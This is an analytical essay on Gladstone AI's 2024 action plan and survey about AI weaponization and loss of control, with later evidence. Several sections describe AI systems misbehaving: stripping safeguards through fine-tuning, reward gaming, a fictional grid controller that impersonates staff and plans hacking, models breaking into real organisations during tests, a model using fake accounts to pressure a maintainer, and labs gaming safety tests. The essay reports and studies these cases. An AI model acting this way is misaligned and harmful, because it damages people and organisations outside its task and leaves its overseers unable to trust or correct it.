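# Gladstone AI's 2024 Action Plan: Weaponization and Loss of Control as Extinction-Level Threats

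## The report, its authors and its sources

In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a four-person consultancy that briefs US officials on artificial intelligence, published *Defense in Depth*, a report paid for by the State Department. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) argued that the most advanced AI systems were creating risks comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction, and that the US government had to intervene. They saw two main routes to catastrophe: people could use AI as a weapon, or an AI system could become too capable for anyone to contain. They defined catastrophic risks as ones running "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction", and newspapers mostly reported the extinction part.

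The report's subtitle is *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, or "the action plan" for short. Most of the reasoning about risk is in an earlier companion document, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* ("the survey"), where Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) explained at length how they thought each kind of harm could come about.

### The commission

The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation funded the report. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris had been briefing officials on AI since 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. In late 2021 the brothers reached the bureau, whose teams already handled chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.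 The bureau wanted a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored.

The State Department did not tell TIME what it decided, but it kept funding work on AI. In 2024 the same office offered $2 million to improve security at AI developers (U.S. Department of State, *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*). In 2026 it offered another $4 million (U.S. Department of State, *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*). It is unclear whether Gladstone's work was connected to either offer.

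Sources disagree on when the report was commissioned. Gladstone's launch text, as quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, gives October 2022, while TIME and GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* give November. The funding notice that fits the commission, the U.S. Department of State's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022), explains most of the conflict, because the department opened the competition on 26 October 2022 and closed it to applicants on 28 November. The department expected to make a single award of $250,000, which is the price TIME found in public records.

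The award probably came even later. HigherGov's *Gladstone Ai Usa*, an entry in a database of federal contractors, dates the company's latest award to 11 January 2023. Gladstone delivered the action plan thirteen and a half months after that, on 26 February 2024, which is close to the thirteen months the authors say they worked on it.

Sources also differ on the founding year, apparently because there are two companies. The same entry lists a Virginia corporation that started in October 2021, and HigherGov's *Gladstone.Ai* lists a Delaware one that started in August 2022.

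The action plan is not a government position. Its first page has a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the US government. A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the plan and made the same point about its views, as Egan reported in *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*.

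### The authors

Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer, was lead author of the action plan. Jeremie Harris, the chief executive, led the survey. The brothers had earlier run an AI startup that went through the incubator Y Combinator while Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, ran it. They told VentureBeat that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had turned their doubts about AI into serious concern because it showed that increasing the size of models reliably improved them. Mark Beall, the third author, came from the Defense Department and was for a time Gladstone's chief executive.

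Jeremie Harris described the firm to VentureBeat as a source of technical advice independent of big technology companies and of "groups with ideological biases". That is fair with regard to funding from the labs, but the authors had interests of their own. Gladstone makes its money by running AI briefings for government employees, and the Action Plan recommends that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI. Beall had already left to start Americans for AI Safety, a political action committee that launched on the same day as the report. These interests don't make the analysis wrong, but they are a reason to check the arguments rather than rely on the State Department's name.

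### How the two documents fit together

Gladstone submitted the survey on 3 November 2023, almost four months before the action plan. Its 128 pages cover the technology, the companies, the risks and the ways dangerous models might spread, with annexes that include a fictional disaster scenario and a long list of questions and answers about loss of control. The action plan condenses the risk analysis and proposes a response. In the plan's opening paragraph, Harris and colleagues state that AI creates WMD-like risks and first cite the "Risks" section of their own survey, so a reader who wants to test that claim has to consult the survey.

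The survey is still available in full, but the only part of the action plan that can still be read is the executive summary, which runs to thirteen pages including the bibliography. TIME, which obtained the whole document before publication, gave its length as 247 pages. A copy that circulated afterwards had 284, many of them references and acknowledgements. The other chapters are now known through what journalists quoted, including the phrase "extinction-level threat to the human species", the sharpest passages about the labs' incentives, and the remarks of anonymous lab employees. These quotations appear without their footnotes or surrounding text, so they are harder to assess than anything in the survey.

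The Action Plan proposes five lines of effort. The executive branch would first impose interim safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain, and set up an observatory to track the technology. It would also train officials and plan for emergencies, and it would fund research into AI safety. Congress would then create an agency with the power to license advanced AI and establish civil and criminal liability. Finally, the United States would seek to write the safeguards into international law and, with its allies, control the supply chain. Harris and colleagues measured the tradeoffs by "AI breakout timelines", meaning the time an actor would need to train from scratch a system equal to the current best. They also offered example limits on computing power.

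### Why these two risks

Weaponization is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm. The full action plan, as quoted by TIME, mentions "catastrophic biological, chemical, or cyber attacks" and swarms of robots. Loss of control is a scenario in which a system pursues goals that differ from those its developers intended (an alignment failure) and is capable enough to escape all human efforts to contain its impact. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The survey mostly calls this category "alignment failure", after its cause, while the action plan mostly calls it "loss of control", after its result.

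The pairing was partly in the commission already. The U.S. Department of State had asked applicants to address "both intentional and accidental negative outcomes including misalignment". Still, the survey covers a wider field before narrowing it, and Harris and colleagues acknowledge there that experts disagree about which risks deserve the most attention. They give five reasons for their choice:

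- Weaponization is already happening. People had used AI to write malware, interfere in elections and impersonate others, though not yet with catastrophic effects.
- Alignment failure is already happening. Developers train chatbots on imperfect measures of what people want, and the chatbots learn to score well on the measure, for example by giving long answers because raters tend to prefer them.
- The default path of the technology probably leads to worse alignment failure. Above some unknown level of capability, the authors expect AI systems to seek power, for instance by avoiding shutdown.
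- Work on these two problems would help with others. A method for reliably controlling what a system does would also make it harder to attack and less prone to accidents.
- Alignment gives rivals a reason to cooperate. The prospect of AI weapons encourages an arms race, but an uncontrollable system endangers whoever builds it.

Only the first three of these reasons are about how dangerous the two risks are. The fourth and fifth are about which framing makes for good policy, and they could hold even if some other risk were larger.

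The second reason is also weaker than it looks, since a chatbot that pads its answers and a system that evades all human control are both "alignment failures" only in a very broad sense. Connecting the two requires the argument about power-seeking, which is the third reason. To support the third, the authors assert that the three leading labs agree that current training methods carry significant alignment risk. They cite the same two references they use elsewhere for the views of Anthropic and OpenAI, so Google DeepMind's agreement has no separate citation there.

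The Action Plan sets aside several other risks. One is accidents, in which a system fails in a situation unlike its training data, perhaps setting off failures in connected systems. Another is attacks on AI systems, such as feeding corrupted inputs to an AI that balances the load on an electrical grid. A third is gradual loss of human agency. Companies run by AI might outcompete companies run by people until humans no longer control the economy, even if no one attacks anything and no system rebels. The survey also has a short passage on AI speeding up science and weapons development in unpredictable ways.

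The omission of accidents is odd, because Harris and colleagues list them in the survey's executive summary, beside weaponization and loss of control, as a plausible source of WMD-level risk within four years. The omission of gradual loss of agency matters more for the threat model. Without it, "loss of control" covers only systems that escape human control, not cases where people willingly hand control over because they benefit from doing so. Even perfectly aligned systems might not prevent that. Harris and colleagues say they are cautious about gradual loss of agency because its timescale and likelihood are unclear, but they say much the same about the capability threshold at which power-seeking would begin.

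### Race dynamics

The Action Plan says that competition between frontier labs makes both risks worse. Frontier labs are organizations, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that build cutting-edge general-purpose AI and either aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI) or could plausibly reach it. The Action Plan defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain.

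The first company to reach AGI can expect most of the economic reward, so each lab gains from moving fast. Safety and security work slows a lab down, and its benefits go largely to everyone else. The full action plan says, in a passage quoted by TIME, that labs lack an immediate incentive to invest in safety measures "that do not deliver direct economic benefits", although some make such investments out of genuine concern. Weak security makes it easier for a foreign state to steal a model and turn it into a weapon, and neglected safety research makes loss of control more likely. A similar contest between countries would add to the pressure to move fast.

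Harris and colleagues offer some evidence for this in the survey. They write that labs had repeatedly loosened access restrictions to attract paying customers, and they cite a leaked Anthropic document predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. Freely downloadable models add to the competitive pressure by reducing the leaders' advantage.

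But the survey also has evidence that the tradeoff between speed and safety is less strict than this. It notes that training on human feedback, a technique from alignment research, became a key ingredient of ChatGPT's commercial success. It also reports that large technology companies weigh public opinion and the threat of regulation when deciding how much to spend on safety. So competition does reward safety work that makes a product more useful or protects a brand. The worry is best read as applying to other safety work, such as guarding against theft by a state or against failures that no customer has seen yet.

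### Two hundred conversations

The authors say they spoke with more than 200 people over the thirteen months. According to the executive summary, they included officials from the US, British and Canadian governments, people at big cloud companies and AI safety groups, specialists in security and computing, and both official and unofficial contacts at the frontier labs. Egan reports that Gladstone told CNN it had spoken to technical and leadership teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

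Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the team already knew the field's main contributors, many of them personally, and tried to reach every "pocket of informed opinion", including skeptics. He said they talked to executives and to policy, safety and capabilities staff at AI labs, as well as to universities in the United States and Britain, AI auditing firms and civil society groups. They also ran workshops where weapons experts from across the US government tried to find flaws in the analysis and the recommendations.

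The interviews are a sensible way to learn what informed people are worried about, and the access seems to have been unusually good. But the authors chose whom to interview, partly through personal connections, and which remarks to print, so the interviews are a poor guide to how many informed people are worried. One lab employee told them that releasing a particular next-generation model openly would be "horribly bad", because its persuasive powers could "break democracy", according to Egan. Others gave informal guesses, between 4% and 20%, of the chance of an AI incident with irreversible global effects in 2024.

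In 200 conversations, one would expect to find a handful of alarming quotations even if nearly everyone else had been calm. The published material does not include a count of how many lab employees thought their employer unprepared, or how many disagreed. Without one, a skeptic who already knew that some people at the labs were frightened learns very little from the quotations. Someone new to the subject may reasonably learn more, since many people don't know that such fears exist inside the companies.

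The interviews are better evidence of specific facts than of general mood. If several researchers independently describe the same security hole at a lab, the hole probably exists, however the authors found those researchers. But because the interviewees are anonymous, even this is hard for an outsider to check. The survey's technical case for both risks relies mainly on published experiments, company documents and academic papers, which anyone can look up.

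## Weaponization: the claim that AI enables mass-casualty attacks

In the sentence on weaponization that TIME printed, Harris and colleagues warned that AI could help people "design and even execute" catastrophic attacks. Designing an attack mostly takes knowledge, which language models are good at supplying, while executing one takes access to a target and, if the attack is physical, materials, equipment and practice. The gap between design and execution nearly disappears in cyberattacks, because a model that can plan one can often run it too. The gap is still wide for biological weapons, and much of the disagreement about this risk is over how much protection it gives.

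### Six forms of weaponization

In the survey, Harris and colleagues list the six forms of weaponized AI that they consider most likely and most harmful in the near term, and add that no such list can be complete. They don't sort the six by how many people each could kill, so the judgments in the last column below are not theirs.

| Form | What the authors fear | Could it kill on a mass scale? |
| --- | --- | --- |
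| Mass cyberattacks | Models that write malware and find security holes, aimed at critical infrastructure | Yes, indirectly, if essential services fail for long enough |
| Disinformation | Floods of coordinated text, images, audio and video, tailored to each reader | Not by itself |
| Autonomous robots | Language models as planners for machines, including drone swarms | Yes, within the limits of the hardware |
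| Psychological manipulation | Chatbots that people become attached to, and cloned voices for fraud or sabotage | Not by itself |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Help with every stage of an attack, and new materials for weapons | Yes, most directly |
| Evasion of supply-chain controls | Ways to build restricted technology from unrestricted materials | Only through the weapon it helps someone build |

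Biological weapons are the clearest case because a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attack. A drone swarm doesn't multiply, so its death toll depends on how many drones the attacker can buy and deliver, which favors states over individuals. Harris and colleagues also raise the prospect of biological agents that target people by race or other inherited traits, though they call this only "conceivable".

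The survey's best-known cyberattack example is a one-line order to crash the North American power grid without leaving a trace, which Egan repeated in the CNN story. The survey presents it as a limiting case and doesn't estimate how long the power would stay off. The death toll depends mostly on the length of the blackout, since hospitals and water systems cope far better with a short one than with one lasting weeks.

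The survey's worst case for disinformation is a lasting loss of trust in institutions, and for manipulation it is confusion inside a military chain of command. Either could help start a war, but people with ordinary weapons would do the killing. Evasion of supply-chain controls matters most for nuclear and other tightly restricted technology. *Revolution or Evolution* (2026), a study from VCDNP, a disarmament center in Vienna, has the heading "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", which suggests that AI helps existing nuclear programs more than it helps newcomers.

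### How a model acquires dangerous skills

Harris and colleagues argue that dangerous skills are a by-product of training. Developers train a language model on a very wide range of text and do not choose each skill it learns. OpenAI did not design GPT-4 to write malware, but GPT-4 learned to write code, and malware is a kind of code. New abilities can also appear from one generation of models to the next. For example, users got GPT-4 to split a complex task into parts and hand them to copies of itself, which its immediate predecessor could not do.

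Testing only partly solves this, because it can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out. If a model fails a dangerous task in testing, somebody else may find prompts that work after the release, so a lab can release a dangerous model in good faith. According to the survey, users kept discovering abilities in GPT-3 long after OpenAI had published it.

The last step is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further to change what it does. Fine-tuning is cheap because nearly all of a model's cost is in the original training. An attacker could use it to add a skill or to remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. There is strong evidence that safeguards can be removed. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers easily trained them out of leading open models, and others in which researchers removed them by accident with less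 than a dollar of computing.

The evidence on adding skills is weaker. The survey claims that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning could make Llama 2, an open model from Meta, able to power "autonomous hacking agents". It cites *Memorizing Transformers*, a 2022 paper about giving language models a longer memory. The citation is probably misnumbered, but the error leaves an important claim without support. Cheap fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model has already learned, so the strength of the original model matters more than the survey implies.

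The survey also overstates how unpredictable new capabilities are. Harris and colleagues write that they are "impossible to predict ahead of time", yet predict three of them in the same document, with some success. The general direction seems easier to predict than the timing. No test can prove that a model lacks a skill, but repeated failure by skilled testers who are free to fine-tune the model is real evidence that it does.

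### How models spread

The survey describes four ways a dangerous model could reach people who would misuse it: the labs' own products, open-access release, theft and sale.

Customers can't download a model that a lab offers as a product, but they can trick it into bypassing its filters. They can also train a smaller model on its answers to copy some of its abilities at low cost. Sale is the route with the least evidence. Harris and colleagues reason that countries cut off from advanced chips will want to buy finished models from American firms, but they give no example of such a deal.

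Open-access release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and modify it. The survey put the delay between a closed model and an open equivalent at as little as nine months. That figure compares the computing power used to train Falcon 180B and GPT-3.5, which is only a rough proxy for ability. The lab insider's "break democracy" warning is about open-access release, but it concerned persuasion, so even if it was right, it doesn't show that release could cause mass casualties. The published quotation doesn't name the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it was ever released.

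The survey's example of theft is LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with selected researchers. In March 2023 someone leaked it, and it spread as a download on the forum 4chan. A Stanford team built a model called Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA for $600, and by some measures Alpaca approached ChatGPT-3.5 on several tasks. Most of the $600 went to buying answers from an OpenAI model, which the team used as training examples. Alpaca illustrates two of the survey's concerns, cheap fine-tuning and copying a model by training on its outputs. But Meta had intended LLaMA for academics, and the Stanford team trained Alpaca to follow instructions, not to carry out attacks.

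The leak is also poor evidence about whether a foreign intelligence service could steal from a closed lab. Harris and colleagues make that fear central to the action plan, and in the survey they judge that security at many frontier labs could not withstand a sustained campaign by a state. They cite no source for this judgment, so it presumably comes from their interviews.

There still seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a leading lab's model weights. The closest public case is probably from January 2024, when a customer's employee leaked a compressed copy of an older model made by the French company Mistral. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled thief leaves few traces and a victim may prefer to keep quiet.

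### The three-year forecast

On 3 November 2023, Harris and colleagues wrote that, within three years, AI systems were "very likely" to show at least some of three abilities: executing catastrophic malware attacks, assisting in bioweapon design, and directing swarms of humanlike autonomous agents. They drew the list from concerns that researchers at frontier labs had expressed publicly and privately.

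The forecast came true as worded, but it was not very demanding, because "at least some" does not require all three and the forecast was about abilities rather than harm.

The swarms, which consist of programs rather than drones, are the clearest success. In 2023 the survey's main illustration was Chaos-GPT, a joke project that gave GPT-4 the goal of destroying humanity. By September 2026 a criminal was using a team of agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). A month later, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a hacking operation with 44 agents. Whether such agents are "humanlike" is debatable, but AI can clearly direct many agents toward a goal.

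The malware claim is harder to assess because of the word "catastrophic". AI can carry out attacks. Anthropic showed that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*). In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that the company would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

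Attackers have such abilities too, though probably weaker ones. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have. Of these, 177 date from 2026, up to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. In most cases AI only assisted a human, but it ran 25 attacks on its own. The total partly reflects how much attention the subject now gets, and only 57 of the incidents were reported by two or more independent publishers. A more telling change is that AI did at least part of the attack work itself in 45% of the 2026 cases, up from 16% in 2025.

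Google's security researchers use a stricter standard for counting than the database's. In November 2026 they described what they called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, carried out by Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, adds that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces.

None of this amounts to a catastrophe. Perhaps the most worrying cases are Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents, reported in The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four of the attacks succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. But breaking into an operator's network is still far from shutting off its service for weeks. In early November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)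 expected an unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly found vulnerabilities. The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

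Motive may partly explain why attackers do less harm than they could. The British agency expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to change their goals much (NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026)). Most hackers want money or secrets, and disabling a power grid gets them neither. A state at war might want to disable one, so this restraint could end suddenly.

Codebreaking may be the more serious ability. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers announced that with Claude Mythos Preview they had found better attacks on a signature scheme called HAWK and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet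 while testing unreleased models. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that two days earlier the NCSC's technology chief had confirmed a new and valid discovery affecting algorithms in current use.

The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods. So the ability has been demonstrated but has caused no known harm, and it came to light a month after the forecast's deadline. It supports the survey's broader point that labs find out what their models can do only by testing them. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which is less reassuring because a third could do the same.

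Most of the public evidence on bioweapon design comes from the labs' own precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make bioweapons. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither statement establishes that the models can provide such help. Still, the survey forecast only assistance with design, and on that reading it was probably right here too.

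No publicly known mass-casualty attack, biological or otherwise, has depended on AI. Three years without such an attack is good evidence against the idea that capable models would quickly lead to frequent disasters, but much weaker evidence about the risk of a rare one. A single engineered pandemic would be enough to prove the Action Plan's warning right.

### The dispute over open models

Edouard Harris told TIME that openly releasing a model is irreversible, and that if it later proves dangerous "all you can do is just take the damage". He is right that a release is permanent, since nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. But whether the damage is unavoidable depends on the kind of attack.

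Defenders can respond to hacking by fixing vulnerabilities in software. Large technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month, according to Martin. A hacking model becomes less dangerous as defenders use similar models to fix the vulnerabilities it can find. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage if they invest in using it. The human body has no equivalent of a software update, so the argument against open release is much stronger for biological skills than for cyber ones.

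The case for open models is substantial, and Edouard Harris himself called open source "overall massively positive for the world". Outside researchers can examine an open model directly. Hospitals and small companies can run one without sending their data to anyone, and defenders who are not on a lab's list of trusted testers can still use one. Supporters also argue for counting only the harm an open model adds to what attackers could already do with closed models or a search engine.

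That is the right comparison, but it is hard to make. A company can see misuse on its own servers, but nobody monitors downloaded copies. The incident database gives its highest grade to cases with evidence such as a provider's own records, so attacks that use open models may well be missing from the count.

Policy has less control over the spread of AI capabilities than the action plan envisioned. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asked in TIME's article whether a US ban would just send open-source developers to Europe. The best open models now come from China, where a US ban would not apply, and are some months behind the best closed models. Training on closed models' outputs probably helps them keep up. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, which is the Alpaca technique on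 a much larger scale.

If open models keep following at that distance, a lab that keeps a dangerous skill to itself will delay its spread only briefly. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Some of the signatories sell the AI that defenders would buy, but the warning is consistent with how closely open models follow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found in the internet's cryptography, do not expect to finish moving their own systems to safer standards until the first half of 2027.

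## Loss of control: the claim that capable AI may resist its makers

Loss of control, unlike weaponization, doesn't require a person who wants to cause harm, which is probably why many people find it harder to take seriously. In the survey, Harris and colleagues argue for it in three steps: developers cannot specify a safe goal for a very capable AI system, they cannot ensure that the system adopts whatever goal they do specify, and most goals would give such a system reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown. Experiments support the first two claims fairly well, but the third depends mostly on theory. Without the third, the argument mostly gives reason to expect systems that misbehave but can still be turned off.

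### Goals that go wrong

Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that stays safe even when a system is extremely good at pursuing it. Developers can't directly measure what they want, so they train on something they can measure. OpenAI trained an AI to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by rewarding it for points. The AI learned to circle the wrong way in an enclosed area, smashing into walls and collecting points, and got a very high score. In another experiment, people rated a simulated robot hand on how well it grabbed a ball. The AI learned to put the hand between the ball and the viewer, so that the hand only looked like it was grabbing the ball.

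Harris and colleagues conclude that a system will game any training objective if developers train it hard enough. That goes beyond the evidence, because these examples became famous for going wrong. The examples do show that developers can easily cause this failure by accident.

Inner alignment is the problem of getting a system to adopt the objective that its developers chose. Researchers trained an AI to reach a coin in a game called CoinRun, with the coin always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old location. The reward had been correct, but the AI had learned a different goal that produced the same behavior during training. Nobody could have seen the difference without moving the coin, so good behavior in tests doesn't prove which goal a system has learned.

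Much of this evidence comes from small systems trained only to play one game. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that language models are much less likely to misunderstand people this badly. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad also expects broad training to make mistakes like the one in CoinRun less likely. Current models do understand instructions far better than the boat did, but a model can understand what people want and still do something else, as happened in one of the 2026 incidents.

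### The electrical-grid scenario

The survey includes a fictional example of how a bad objective could end in disaster. An AI system balances electricity on the Eastern and Western Interconnections, the two largest grids in North America. Its objective is to minimize the gap between supply and consumption. To help it predict consumption, its operators let it read news, social media and private data, and give it access to the web and a way to send messages.

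The system does well in simulations, but after deployment it works out that the easiest way to close the gap is for nobody to use electricity. It plans to overload parts of the grid, and to impersonate senior staff by email so that junior workers will switch off protective equipment. If that fails, it will launch a team of hacking agents.

Harris and colleagues admit that the story is simplified but insist that the objective is realistic. The objective is one of the story's weaker parts. Blackouts are the most obvious way for a grid controller to fail, so engineers would penalize them. Testing in simulation would probably also expose a system that preferred zero demand, unless the simulation could not produce a blackout or the system hid its plan.

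The Action Plan argues that countering individual strategies doesn't work against a much better player. People can't beat a superhuman AI at the strategy game StarCraft by preparing for the last trick it used, because it will find another one. This argument is good if the system is as far ahead of people in the real world as game-playing AIs are in StarCraft, which the scenario assumes.

### A theorem about shutdown

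Harris and colleagues expect sufficiently capable systems to avoid being turned off, gather resources and resist changes to their goals, almost regardless of what those goals are. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. A system can't finish its task if it is turned off, and more resources help it do the task better, so an AI could behave this way without anything like human ambition or fear.

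*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea a mathematical form. Suppose an AI can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, then, ignoring ties, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four require the AI to stay on, so staying on is the best choice three times in four.

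The theorem doesn't need the random draws. Any four different values, say 9, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of these, and staying on is best in the other 18. "Most" goals favor staying on in the sense that, for any such set of values, more of the rearrangements favor staying on than favor shutdown.

Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals:

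POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from situation s, and R(s) is the reward it gets for being there. E is an average over possible reward functions. γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

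The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most scoring rules therefore favor avoiding the ghosts, including rules very different from the game's own.

### Do trained systems fit the theorem?

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations, an agent that can see everything relevant, and perfectly optimal behavior. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks usually don't meet these conditions. They also point out that developers try to choose good reward functions, so counting every rearrangement equally may be misleading. In the example with four outcomes, a developer who wanted an obedient system would give shutdown the highest value whenever someone asked for it. Whether that would work again depends on outer and inner alignment, so the theorem adds less to the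 survey's argument than it first seems to.

A more basic problem is that rewards during training change how a system behaves, but the trained system needn't be trying to get reward, and the AI in CoinRun wasn't. So a theorem about the best way to collect reward doesn't directly describe the systems that training produces.

Turner came to think this was a very serious problem. In May 2023, about six months before Gladstone submitted the survey, he added a note to his blog post about the theorem, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

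Later theorems get closer to real systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumptions of optimal behavior and full information. It relies instead on developers being able to redirect the same decision-making process toward many different goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers all the goals that would fit the rewards an agent received in training. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent that had learned one of these goals would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Turner considers his work with Tadepalli more relevant to real AI than the original theorem. But by September 2024 he had become less pessimistic about technical alignment and thought most of the remaining danger came from misuse.

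Thorstad objects to the step from "power is useful" to "AI will take over". Money is useful to almost everyone, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. A catastrophe requires a system that wants power enough to accept disempowering humanity to get it, and the theorem doesn't establish that AI systems will want power that much.

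He also argues against counting outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the system can never leave once it enters. If there were ten of these and three ways of staying on, the same arithmetic would give a ten in thirteen chance that the system ends up counting sheep. If real systems would do that, developers could easily fix the problem by adding such states. If a sensible system would instead treat all ten as much the same, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to its behavior.

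I­t seems to me that 

this defeats the counting argument, but it leaves the simpler point that a system with a task to finish can't finish it while it is off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence along these lines. Its conclusion is that the idea predicts behavior better if AI systems will have chances to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. That is a reason to worry more as systems become more capable, though it doesn't give anyone a probability.

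### Recklessness and resistance

By 2026 there was evidence from real systems. In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. By September the company had disclosed a fourth case.

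In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but the company found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic most wants a model to recognize a real target and stop without prompting. According to a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, this happened only in the most recent of the first three cases.

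These are alignment failures somewhat like CoinRun, in that behavior that was fine in training continued where it wasn't. They are not examples of a system resisting control, because nobody was trying to stop the models, and the models were pursuing the answer to an exercise, not their own survival. Better training and properly isolated tests should reduce this kind of recklessness, but a system that resisted control might work around both.

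In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful (UK AI Security Institute, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

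This is a problem for Thorstad's argument from moral understanding, since the model apparently had that understanding and attacked anyway. However, it was pursuing an assigned task, and newer Claude models attacked less. But the model was willing to deceive people, as a system that resisted its developers would need to be.

### Containment at the labs

The incidents also make some of the action plan's anonymous testimony more believable. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes one employee who worried that their lab couldn't stop an AGI from escaping its control, even though the lab thought AGI might be near. Another employee described what the plan called a "lax approach to safety" that came from a desire not to slow down.

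A third person, with direct knowledge of one lab's practices, thought the lab was gaming its safety tests. A developer who knows the test questions in advance can train a model to pass, and it is easier to teach a model to hide dangerous behavior than to remove that behavior.

Three anonymous people can't establish how common these problems were. Still, Anthropic has a strong reputation for caution, and even its models got out of a test environment that was supposed to be closed.

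*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, while noting that the evidence could still support the old rating.

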